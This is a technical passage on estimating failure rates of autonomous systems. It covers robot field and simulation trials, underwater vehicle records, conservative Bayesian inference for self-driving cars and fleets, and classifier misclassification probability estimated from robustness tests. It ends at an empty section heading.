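Even the wider interval doesn't apply to Oz on a farm. The simulation parameters covered the range of permitted fields but didn't match how often farmers have each kind. The simulated ground was probably rougher than real ground. The simulated rows were much shorter than real ones, which are typically 100 metres or more, so the robot made far more U-turns per metre weeded. A bug in the simulation scripts delayed the robot's stop in 14 of the failed runs. If those runs had no other failure, the share of runs that failed falls to 44.5%.

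Meanwhile, Naïo tested the same software in five field sessions, typically with one or two hours of actual testing each. The testers noted 23 navigation failures. The researchers didn't see these results until they had analysed their own, which makes the comparison fairly convincing:

| Problem | Found in the field | Found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| U-turns that leave the robot badly placed for the next row | Yes | Yes |
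| Wrong guesses about direction when the robot briefly loses the row | Yes | Yes |
| Slow alignment at the start of a row | Yes | Only with an added check |
| U-turns that take more space than allowed | No | Yes |
| Seeing one red stake as two | Yes | No |
| Skidding that upsets the position estimate | Yes | No |
| Late stop after an error | No | False alarm |
| Excessive speed downhill | No | False alarm |

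In two simulated runs the robot also seemed to miss the end of a row, which never happened in the five field sessions. Naïo later saw rare cases in the field but had not diagnosed them, so it is unclear whether the cause is the same. Simulation reproduced three of the five confirmed problems from the field, including the U-turn problem, which caused 15 of the 23 field failures and led Naïo to rewrite the U-turn function from scratch. Naïo's usual single simulated mission had not revealed this problem. Simulation was very effective at finding faults here, even with crude physics, but it missed the double stakes because the simulated images were too clean, and the skidding because the simplified wheels could not reproduce it.

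A fault-hunting test can still support a claim about the failure rate if its conditions are at least as hard as those the robot meets in use. If a repaired Oz passed tests in 300 independent virtual fields, and real fields were no harder on average, its real failure rate would probably be below 1 in 100 missions. That assumption about real fields is doubtful for Oz, because skidding and misleading images occur on farms but not in the simulator.

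### What a small sample can establish

In *Agibot*, Islam, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) present a low-cost research robot that drives along rows, drops seeds into containers and pushes over selected plants. They tested it on a soil-covered course with 3D-printed plants and imitation seeds. It dispensed 52 of 55 seeds correctly, a failure rate of 5.5%.

The uncertainty around this figure is large. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the failure rate x at which three or fewer failures in 55 attempts would have a chance of only 2.5%:

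Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(55, k) × x^k × (1 − x)^(55−k) = 0.025

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts fail. This gives x = 15.1%. The same calculation for three or more failures gives a lower end of 1.1%. The robot might therefore drop one seed in 7 or one in 90. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 failures, or 1,760 attempts. The robot also pushed over all 43 of the plants it attempted, but the 95% upper limit on that failure rate is 6.7%, so even this perfect record doesn't show that pushing plants is more reliable than dispensing seeds.

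A larger trial of the whole system gave a clearer result. The robot attempted its two tasks on a course with 26 targets per run. In half of the 50 runs, it used a camera to check each action and retried if it had failed. Without the check, 21 of 650 actions failed (95% interval 2.0% to 4.9%), and with the check, 6 of 650 failed (0.3% to 2.0%). These intervals are somewhat too narrow, because actions in the same run share their conditions. One run on heavy soil ended about 85% of the way through the course, which could account for all four failures in that group. Islam and colleagues conclude that the trials show what the robot can do, but not how reliable it would be in real fields.

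*From Sky to Soil* (2026) reports a similar result outdoors for a robot that flies to a site, drills a hole and drops in a seed. The robot succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 2.1% to 16.2% for the failure rate. In the three failures, one seed was deformed, one landed outside the hole and one was moved by the wind. The Agibot trials varied light and soil but not wind, so more attempts on the Agibot course would not have revealed the wind problem. The two samples are too small to show whether working outdoors made failure more likely.

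A small trial can detect a large difference between simulated and real performance. The underwater robot in *AquaCap* (2026), which writes its own grasping programs, grasped its target in 61% of simulated attempts but in only 2 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 61%, the chance of two or fewer successes would be only about 1%. The ten real attempts are therefore good evidence that the simulation was too optimistic, although they leave the real rate very uncertain.

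A short field trial can be enough to estimate a failure rate when failures are frequent. *LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that uses learned vision and planning to drive between rows of corn. In 12 runs of 74.6 metres each, the robot had 61 collisions, or one every 15 metres, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 19 metres. After each collision, a person put it back in the middle of the row. Deaths caused by cars are so much rarer that even 271 million miles of driving is too little to estimate their rate.

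The same robot crossed an 8.7-metre gap in the plants without a collision in 14 of 15 runs. An older camera-based system did so in 1 of 15 runs and a laser-based system in 8, so the advantage over the older camera system is clear despite the small sample. In ordinary rows, the three systems performed about equally, and all did worse than originally reported. Tommaselli and colleagues attribute the worse results to uneven ground and dense late-season leaves. A failure rate measured in one season may therefore be much too low for another.

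Across all their trials, they attributed 29 of the robot's collisions to perception errors or a blocked view, compared with 70 for the older camera-based approach. Other collisions had physical causes, such as bumps in the ground or steering that couldn't follow the planned path. Better vision would not prevent these, so test scores for the learned vision alone could not predict the robot's collision rate.

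### Longer records from underwater vehicles

The best data for estimating failure rates come from underwater gliders, which can stay at sea for months. *Underwater glider reliability and implications for survey design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) covers 205 deployments by 12 European laboratories between 2008 and 2012. Deep-water gliders had about a 50% chance of completing a 90-day mission, and shallow-water gliders had a 59% chance of completing 30 days.

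If the daily failure rate λ is constant, the chance of lasting t days is e^(−λt). The deep-water glider figure then gives λ = ln 2 / 90, or one mission ending early per 130 days at sea, and the shallow-water figure gives one per 57 days. The constant rate is a rough assumption because faults left over from preparation may appear in the first few days.

Operators can accept such rates because they can send more gliders. If three deep-water gliders fail independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one completes 90 days. Brito and colleagues used their estimates to calculate how many spare gliders a six-month survey would need. Spare vehicles offer no equivalent remedy when a self-driving car kills someone.

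Some failures at sea are serious, however. Hereau and colleagues cite a record of 297 glider missions, of which 49 ended with a critical problem and 9 with the loss of the robot. The loss rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 5.7%. Applying this average to harder missions would be risky, because a fault that sends a vehicle to the surface in open water can trap it under ice. The University of Gothenburg lost its underwater vehicle Ran beneath a floating Antarctic glacier in January 2024 (Marine Technology News, *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy*, 2025).

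Newer records are either small or hard to interpret. *Hurricane Gliders Mission Metrics*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, lists six gliders for the 2025 hurricane season, all recovered. Even if the loss rate were 39% per mission, there would still be a 5% chance of no losses in six missions.

Ocean News' *Australian Maritime College and HII Report Near-Perfect Availability* gives a much larger figure. One REMUS 100, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle, completed 935 deployments in seven years, with two days of downtime caused by material issues. If none of these missions had failed, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 1 in 310. But the operator and the manufacturer, who announced the result together, counted days out of service, which would not include a mission where the vehicle returned on time with useless data.

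Operators rarely publish the detailed fault logs that would settle such questions. An exception is *Reliability of two REMUS-100 AUVs based on fault log analysis*, which reports the faults from 186 missions. *Failure Modes and Reliability Analysis of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) still lists limited data as one of the field's main challenges.

### A model of the risk to people

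Some agricultural robots can injure people, so the target for them has to be much stricter. Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, studied a robot that controls mildew on strawberry plants by treating them at night with ultraviolet light, which damages human eyes. The most worrying case is a person approaching from the side while the robot moves from one row to the next.

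Adam and colleagues built a model in which a person, the robot and its object detector each move between a few states, with a stated probability for each step. The person can be more than 7 metres away, between 3 and 7 metres away, or within 3 metres. The robot pauses if its detector detects the person in either outer zone. The model counts an injury whenever the person gets within 3 metres during a change of rows. A program calculates the probability of an injury from all possible sequences of steps.

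| Detector | Detects a person beyond 7 m | Detects a person at 3–7 m | Reduction in injury risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or not working | 0% | 0% | None |
| Normal | 40% | 70% | About 10-fold |
| High-performance | 99% | 99% | About 100-fold |

Adam and colleagues model a better warning system as making people more aware of the danger. An aware person continues towards the robot with probability 0.5 at each of the first two steps and 0.3 at the last, so the chance of walking straight into the danger zone is 7.5%. The chance is 24.5% for a less aware person and 100% for someone determined to reach the robot. In the full model, greater awareness lowered the risk with every detector, but awareness alone didn't make the risk acceptable. A warning also has no effect in the model on a curious person who has decided to take a closer look.

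These results help in deciding which safety measure to buy, but they don't provide a failure rate for a real robot. Adam and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, including the 99%, so the 100-fold reduction applies only if a real detector is that accurate on a farm at night.

The model also assumes that detections are independent. In a simplified case, a person crosses both outer zones and the detector has one chance to detect them in each. If its misses are independent, a 99% detector misses the person both times in 1 case out of 10,000. If it misses the same people in both zones, perhaps because they wear dark clothes, it fails in 1 case out of 100. Developers who use such a model should therefore test the detector on whole approaches by the same person rather than on unrelated images.

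## Combining partial prior knowledge with failure-free operation

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is one way to make up for a short operating record. It gives the most pessimistic conclusion that a partly specified prior allows.

The idea came from nuclear safety. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how Britain licensed the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Originally, the reactor's protection software had to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that anyone reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this step is valid. Before any testing, it requires 99.91%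 confidence in 1 in 10,000, because software that misses that target might fail every time. Tests without failures soon rule out software that bad, so much less prior confidence is then enough.

In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad recount how researchers have since applied CBI to classifiers, self-driving cars and claims that software has no faults.

### What the assessor has to state

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to cars. Let X be the unknown failure rate, here the number of deaths per mile. The assessor makes two statements about it:

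Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

The engineering goal ε is the rate the developers aimed for, and the prior confidence θ is the probability that they achieved it. The floor p_l is the lowest physically possible rate, which is above zero because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. In the main example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the rate for US drivers, and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵. Simulation or the verification of a simple safety subsystem might supply θ, but in 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that supporting priors as strong as cars need was still an unsolved problem.

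The two statements leave most of the prior unspecified. With θ = 90%, that 90% probability could lie anywhere between the floor and the goal. The other 10% could be on cars that narrowly miss the goal or on cars that kill someone every day. Infinitely many priors fit the two statements, and the assessor wants the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claimed bound p.

### Why the worst prior has only two points

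The likelihood of k failures in n miles is L(x) = x^k (1 − x)^(n−k), where x is the failure rate per mile. Zhao and colleagues prove that the lowest confidence comes from a prior with only two possible failure rates. The proof starts from any prior that fits the statements and changes it step by step to lower the confidence.

Assume that p is above ε. Divide the possible rates into those up to ε, those between ε and p, and those above p. Within each range, there is a single rate whose likelihood equals the average likelihood over the whole range, so one can move all of the range's probability to that rate without changing the result. Call the three rates x₁, x₂ and x₃, and let β be the probability in the middle range. The posterior confidence in p is then

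[θL(x₁) + βL(x₂)] / [θL(x₁) + βL(x₂) + (1 − θ − β)L(x₃)]

A car in the middle range misses the engineering goal but still satisfies the claim. Any prior probability in that range supports the claim, so the worst prior puts none there (β = 0).

That leaves the positions of x₁ and x₃. The confidence is lowest when L(x₁) is as small as possible and L(x₃) is as large as possible. If nothing has failed, L falls as the rate rises, so the worst x₁ is ε, the top of its range, and the worst x₃ is just above p.

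In the worst case, the car either only just meets its goal or only just fails the claim. These two cases are the hardest to tell apart by driving the car. They are the least favourable interpretation of what the assessor was willing to state, though no assessor believes that the failure rate must be one of these two values.

### How many miles the prior saves

For a record without failures, the worst-case confidence in p is

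θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This is easier to follow in odds. The prior odds that the car is the good one are θ/(1 − θ), and n clean miles multiply them by ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))^n, which for small rates is very nearly e^((p − ε)n). To reach the required confidence c, the odds must rise to c/(1 − c). Solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With θ = 90%, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. The logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, and dividing it by p − ε gives 69 million failure-free miles. With θ = 10%, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, a factor of 171, and the car needs 476 million miles. The RAND calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million.

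Zhao and colleagues also consider agricultural and industrial vehicles in restricted areas, with a goal of 1 failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of 1 in 1,000. The formula gives these distances for the two cases:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Car on public roads | Agricultural or industrial vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million miles | 5,710 miles |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,270 |
| 80% | 144 million | 1,730 |
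| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| 95% or more | 0 | 0 |
| Classical test, no prior | 275 million | 2,995 |

A vehicle moving at 5 miles per hour covers 830 miles in a week of continuous operation. For the car, Waymo's present fleet would take about four months to drive 69 million miles, but hardly any other company could drive that far.

The saving depends mostly on the prior confidence θ. In the car example, a θ of about 50% requires the same distance as the classical test, and a lower θ requires more. Even at 90%, the 69 million miles only double the odds, so most of the final confidence comes from the prior, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculations.

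Making the goal more ambitious barely reduces the distance required. If the developers aimed for a thousandth of the human rate instead of a hundredth, with the same 90% confidence, the distance would fall only from 69.2 to 68.6 million miles. An assessor usually gains more from a modest goal that can be held with greater confidence. Anyone who is 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement should be at least as sure of a tenfold one, and if that confidence is 94%, the distance falls to 20 million miles. But the goal, ε, has to stay well below the claimed rate, p. Once ε exceeds about three-quarters of p, a 90% prior requires more miles than the classical test, because the two rates are hard to tell apart by driving.

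### Overconfident priors and claims below the goal

If θ is at least c, the formula gives zero or negative miles. An assessor who is already 95% sure of the engineering goal can therefore make the claim at 95% confidence without any road testing. This is logically sound, but it means that road testing no longer checks the prior.

CBI protects against errors in the parts of the prior that the assessor left unspecified, but not against a θ that is too high. Suppose the assessor sets θ at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%. After 69 million fatality-free miles, the assessor will report 95% confidence, but the correct worst-case figure is 68%. In practice, an overstated θ seems a bigger danger than a wrongly shaped prior, because θ is the number that a developer has most reason to exaggerate.

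The method also can't support any bound below the engineering goal. If p is lower than ε, all of θ could lie between the two. The prior would then give no probability to values at or below p, so the worst-case confidence would stay at zero however far the fleet drives.

Bishop and colleagues found the same limit for a related measure and thought it too pessimistic, since most experts who watched a system work for long enough would come to believe that its failure rate was below the original goal. They suggest adding a prior probability that the software has no faults at all. Even if this probability starts small, it approaches 1 as the system keeps running without failure. They think experts would be more comfortable arguing that simple, formally verified software may be perfect than estimating the chance that complex software has an extremely low failure rate. That argument could work for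 a safety subsystem that only has to stop the vehicle, but it is hard to see how it could apply to an object detector, which everyone expects to make some mistakes.

### Comparison with fully stated priors

With no failures, the uniform prior again requires the same mileage as the classical test, 275 million miles for the car. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates close to 0 and 1 and requires about 176 million miles. Both are much less than the 476 million miles that CBI requires at θ = 10%.

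Both default priors reach 95% sooner than CBI, even though they start with a much lower probability that the car is as safe as a human driver. Before any driving, that probability is about 1 in 92 million under the uniform prior and about 1 in 15,000 under the Jeffreys prior. The rest of their probability is spread over implausibly high death rates, such as one every ten miles, which the first few hundred failure-free miles rule out. CBI places the rest just above the human rate, which takes hundreds of millions of miles to rule out.

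Priors that engineers fit to their own beliefs can be worse. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that the rate is below ε and, for convenience, chooses an exponential prior that matches this belief. Under that prior, the probability that the rate exceeds a given value falls tenfold each time that value increases by ε. The human rate is 100 times ε, so the prior implies a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that the car is worse than a human. No evidence could justify such confidence, which would make any road test seem unnecessary.

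Additional prior beliefs can make CBI less pessimistic if the assessor can justify them. Suppose the assessor with the 90% prior can also justify putting half of the remaining 10% on cars that are over ten times as deadly as human drivers. The worst-case prior then puts only 5% probability just above the human rate, and the required distance falls from 69 million to 19 million miles. Each additional belief needs its own evidence, but the calculation shows how much that evidence would reduce the required distance.

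### After a fatality

Failures change where the worst prior puts its weight. If a car has killed someone, the least favourable way to meet the engineering goal is to be so safe that a death is almost inconceivable, because such a car is a very poor explanation of what happened. The worst x₁ therefore moves from ε down to the floor p_l. As long as it stays there and the observed rate k/n is no higher than p, the distance needed after k deaths is

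n ≈ {k × ln(p/p_l) + ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)]} / p

If a company has a first fatal crash after driving the required 69 million miles, it may find no design fault, blame bad luck, leave the car unchanged and keep its 90% prior. To restore the same claim, it would then need about 1.49 billion further miles without a death, whereas a classical assessor would ask for 435 million miles in total. Driving the 1.49 billion miles would take Waymo's present fleet more than seven years, and the company would surely have changed the software long before then.

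Most of the extra distance comes from the floor, which affects the result only after a failure and deserves careful thought in that case. With a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the total falls from 1.56 billion to about 920 million miles. If the assessor could show that the whole 90% is at the engineering goal, the total would be 496 million miles. A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ means one death in over 300 years of all US driving, so a higher floor should be easy to defend.

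Zhao and colleagues also compare priors for stricter bounds. In one case, there is a single death and the bound is 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile. In the other, there are 43 deaths, the number expected over 5 billion miles from a car 20% safer than human drivers, and the bound is that car's rate, 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile.

| Prior | Miles needed after one death | Miles needed after 43 deaths |
|---|---|---|
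| Uniform | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys | 0.95 billion | 6.33 billion |
| CBI, θ = 90% | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

They also list classical figures of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles, but those are the distances a car with exactly that rate must drive to show that it beats human drivers, which is a different question. A classical 95% limit at the same bounds requires as many miles as the uniform prior does.

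Zhao and colleagues argue that the large CBI figures serve public safety because they avoid hidden optimism. This argument is persuasive for one death but much less so for 43. A fleet with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles has an observed rate one-sixteenth of the claimed bound, and few statisticians would still doubt the claim. The results from the two default priors differ by only 1% here, so the data now matter far more than the choice between them. CBI remains pessimistic because two statements about the prior are too few to describe a car whose rate probably lies between ε and p. An assessor who has seen that many failures should specify more of the prior.

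For claims very close to the engineering goal, the extra distance needed after a first death levels off at 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, regardless of c and θ. This is mainly of theoretical interest, because the company would already need to have driven over 100 billion miles.

### A worst case for one measure can be optimistic for another

So far the measure has been confidence in a bound. An insurer might prefer the expected failure rate, which is the average of the posterior and equals the probability of a death in the next mile. The worst prior for this measure again has two points, with θ at ε. But the remaining 1 − θ sits at a rate q that depends on the length of the test:

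expected rate ≤ [θε(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)q(1 − q)^n] / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

where q takes the value that makes the right-hand side largest. That value is usually close to 1/n. If the rate were much higher, the test would probably have exposed it, and if it were much lower, it would add little to the average.

Using the wrong worst-case prior can cause large errors. For the car with a 90% prior and 1 million fatality-free miles, the correct worst-case prior puts the other 10% near one death per million miles. The expected rate could then be as high as 3.9 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly four times the human rate. An assessor who reused the prior from the bound calculation, which puts the 10% just above the human rate, would get 0.12 deaths per 100 million miles. This is too low by a factor of 33 and would make the car look nine times safer than a human driver.

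An assessor can just as easily make the reverse mistake. After 100 million failure-free miles, the q that gives the worst expected rate has dropped slightly below the human rate. Both points of the prior with this q now satisfy the claim that the car is no worse than a human. An assessor who used that prior to check the claim would therefore report 100% confidence, but the correct worst-case confidence is 96.4%.

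Zhao and colleagues point out that such errors always lead to unjustified optimism. The correct prior by definition gives the worst possible value, so no other prior that fits the statements can give a worse one. An assessor therefore has to choose the measure first and then find the worst prior for it.

The expected failure rate can fall very quickly at the start of testing. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After only 50 demands without failure, it falls to about 1 in 1,750. But they warn against using this number to calculate the chance of surviving many future demands, because that chance has a different worst-case prior.

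### Predicting future operation without failure

A regulator deciding whether to let a fleet operate for another year mainly needs to know how likely the fleet is to finish that year without a serious accident. It is easier to show that this probability is high than to show that the failure rate is very low, because the probability covers only a limited distance.

The simplest argument starts from the possibility that the software has no dangerous faults. Let f be the probability of this, and q the failure rate if there are faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of n demands without failure as

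f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

However large n becomes, the result never falls below f. They use this to explain how aircraft certification can work. Testing before certification might include only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion in its lifetime. But at first the regulator only needs confidence in a small fleet for, say, six months. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

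Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this into a rule for vehicle fleets. They specify only f and take the worst case over all possible values of q. The answer then depends on how far the fleet will drive relative to how far it has already driven. If f is 90%, the chance that it covers another five times its past distance without an accident is at least 94%. For a required confidence of 95%, they calculate how large f has to be:

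| Future distance as a multiple of past distance | Prior probability of no dangerous faults |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

An assessor who sees only a 50% chance that the software is free of dangerous faults can therefore be 95% confident that it will run without a dangerous failure for another fifth of the distance already driven.

A growing fleet uses up this distance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet drives k times its past distance in √(k + 1) − 1 times its past operating time. With k = 5, a year without accidents supports about 17 more months of operation, rather than the five years it would support if the fleet stayed the same size. A sudden increase in production shortens the period further, so a regulator can limit the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

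Bishop and colleagues consider this most suitable for an autonomous crane or a truck in a mine. They don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for public roads has a failure rate of exactly zero. For a short test phase, though, a very low rate is almost as good as zero. If a car's accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, the chance of an accident in the first million kilometres is no more than 1%, which is small compared with the 10% risk they allow in that example.

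Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem, in which the assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and gives a probability for each. Given the system's record of successes and any failures, their theorem gives the lowest possible chance that it handles the next m demands without failure. As in the earlier results, the worst prior puts the probability of each range on a single point, usually at one end.

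They compared CBI with the uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough to claim a 99% chance of surviving 46 more, a 90% chance of surviving 500 more or an 82% chance of surviving 1,000 more. For CBI, they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate: up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and a second limit, and above that limit. They tried second limits of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 100,000. CBI required between about 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands to support the same claims, roughly ten times as many.

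The difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior between those limits. The prior gives a probability of 99.99% to rates above 1 in 10,000, but spreads it evenly up to 1, so a few thousand failure-free demands eliminate nearly all of it. CBI can put the whole 99.99% on a rate that is much harder to detect. For the claim about 46 demands, the worst choice is about 1 failure in 4,200. If the assessor took more and more probabilities from the uniform prior, the CBI answer would approach 4,602. An assessor who has no real evidence for the uniform shape cannot justify using 4,602.

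After a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing. With one failure counted this way, the 46-demand claim requires 9,229 demands under the uniform prior, up from 4,602, and between 52,000 and 63,000 under CBI. With up to nine failures, CBI requires five to seven times as many demands as the uniform prior.

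After a failure, sometimes no amount of further testing is enough to meet a reliability target. The worst-case prior puts all the probability for the best range of failure probabilities on perfect software, which the failure rules out. As the failure-free record after that grows, the worst-case chance of surviving m more demands can only approach (1 − y)^m, where y is the top of the next range. Suppose y is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor wants an 82% chance of 1,000 more demands without failure. The worst-case chance can never exceed 37%, even after a billion successes.

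With only two ranges, the worst-case chance after a single failure is zero. The same happens in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, where Strigini and Povyakalo have the assessor state only the probability that the software has no faults. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, though it looks absurd for a system that has just handled a million demands correctly, is consistent with what the assessor stated, because the failure rules out perfect software and the prior contains no other reason for confidence. To have any confidence left after a failure, the assessor must already have had evidence that the system is very reliable but imperfect. That is the realistic case for a learned component, and a test of the component can provide such evidence only if it measures how often the component is wrong.

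## Estimating a classifier's failure probability from robustness tests and expected use

The most direct way to estimate how often a classifier errs is to count its mistakes on labelled images. By the 3/p rule, showing that it errs on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs takes about 30,000 images without a mistake, and someone must label each one. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method intended to get more information from each labelled image. It also tests many slightly altered copies of the image and weights the results by how often such inputs occur in use. Dong and colleagues refined the method's treatment of images in 2022 and added case studies on robots. Both groups wanted the method to supply the prior knowledge that earlier Bayesian assessments of whole vehicles had assumed.

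### The misclassification probability as a sum over cells

The misclassification probability (pmi) is Pai's sum over the operational profile, written as an integral because the method treats pixel values as continuous:

pmi = ∫ (1 if the classifier is wrong on input x, otherwise 0) × Op(x) dx

Op(x) is the probability density of input x in use.

Nobody can calculate this integral directly, because nobody knows the correct label of every possible image. The method therefore divides the input space into m cells, each so small that all inputs in it should share one correct label. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the classifier is wrong on a random input from that cell. Then

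pmi = Σ (i = 1 to m) Opᵢ × λᵢ

The label on one image is the correct answer for every image in its cell, so a computer can generate thousands of altered copies and check the classifier's answers without further human work.

### Why robustness has to refer to the correct label

Estimating λᵢ is close to a problem that robustness researchers already study. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the local probabilistic robustness of a classifier at an input x as

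PR(x, γ) = Pr(the classifier gives x + δ the same answer as x)

where δ is a random change no larger than γ. Most robustness research looks at the worst case instead, and asks whether any change of that size can alter the answer. The two measures can differ enormously. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested 229 image classifiers, including one trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a strong attack. But when random noise changed each pixel by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, it still gave the right answer for 97.6% of the altered copies of images it had classified correctly. The pmi depends on the second kind of figure, since nobody is searching for the worst possible image in normal use.

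A classifier can also be robust but wrong. One that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly robust because its answer never changes. Dong and colleagues therefore count an altered copy as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier astute at an input if it gives the correct label there and everywhere nearby, and λᵢ is the share of a cell where the classifier is not astute. The distinction between robustness and astuteness is easy to miss in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that the code for an earlier study had measured robustness on a set of images that included some the classifier got wrong even before they were altered.

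The results also show why robustness alone is a poor guide to reliability. The table compares the ordinary classifier with one that had adversarial training, meaning it was trained on the altered images most likely to fool it. Each overall figure is the product of the rows above it, and assumes that any image the classifier misclassified at the start stays misclassified.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
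|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 94.9% | 83.8% |
| Of those, still correct with noise up to 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Correct overall with noise up to 0.03 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
| Of those, still correct with noise up to 0.1 | 61.7% | 96.6% |
| Correct overall with noise up to 0.1 | 58.5% | 81.0% |

The adversarially trained classifier is more robust at both noise levels, but it is more reliable only when the noise is strong.

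### How large a cell can be

All inputs in a cell must have the same correct label, so the cell's size depends on how close together differently labelled inputs can be. Yang and colleagues measured this separation in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, and called a dataset r-separated if images from different classes are always at least 2r apart.

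| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes (2r) | r | Usual noise size in robustness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

Two regions of radius r around differently labelled images cannot overlap, so Dong and colleagues chose a radius slightly below r (0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10). They report that r is normally 3 to 7 times the usual noise size, but in Yang and colleagues' measurements that ratio applies to the full distance 2r, so r exceeds the noise by less than they suggest. For SVHN, r is only 1.5 times the usual noise size.

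The method assumes that the task has such a minimum distance and that the available data reveal it. It also assumes that every input in a cell smaller than r has the same correct label. Neither assumption is certain. SVHN is separated only after removing three of its 73,257 training images. Two of these are copies of one picture with different labels, and the third is extremely noisy. More data can never increase the distance between the closest pair, so a sample can overestimate r but not underestimate it. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating r as labelled data arrive from operation, and redrawing the cells if r changes much.

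### Estimating how often each cell occurs

The method has four steps: divide the inputs into cells, estimate how often each cell occurs, sample errors within each cell, and combine the results. Both papers demonstrate the method on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to distinguish two classes of points in a square. The classes could represent red and green traffic lights. The assessor has to give an upper bound on the pmi. The researchers estimated r at 0.004013, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which divides the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

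For the second step, they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump over each recorded input and adds the bumps up. For a single input variable and n recorded inputs X₁ to Xₙ, the estimate is

Op(x) ≈ (1/(n × h)) × Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

where K is the shape of the bump and h its width. The probability of a cell is then the density at its centre times the cell's area. To find out how uncertain this is, the researchers drew new datasets at random from the original one, repeated the estimate for each and measured the spread.

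This step needs no labels, so a fleet's raw camera recordings would do. But it assumes that the recorded inputs represent those the classifier will meet in use, which is probably the most important assumption in the method. Training data usually doesn't satisfy it, because developers balance the data so that the classifier learns rare cases as well as common ones. The detector from the first section misses about 0.2% of pedestrians in a city where heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters, but the estimate would be 5.1% if half of the recordings showed heavy rain. If the recordings contained too little rain, the estimate would be too low. Dong and colleagues propose reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation.

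The estimate also depends on the bump width, h. In the square, cross-validation gave h = 0.2, which is 50 times the width of a cell. An estimate this smooth can't show that real inputs cluster in a narrow band, for example along the boundary between the two classes, where most errors occur.

### Sampling errors within a cell

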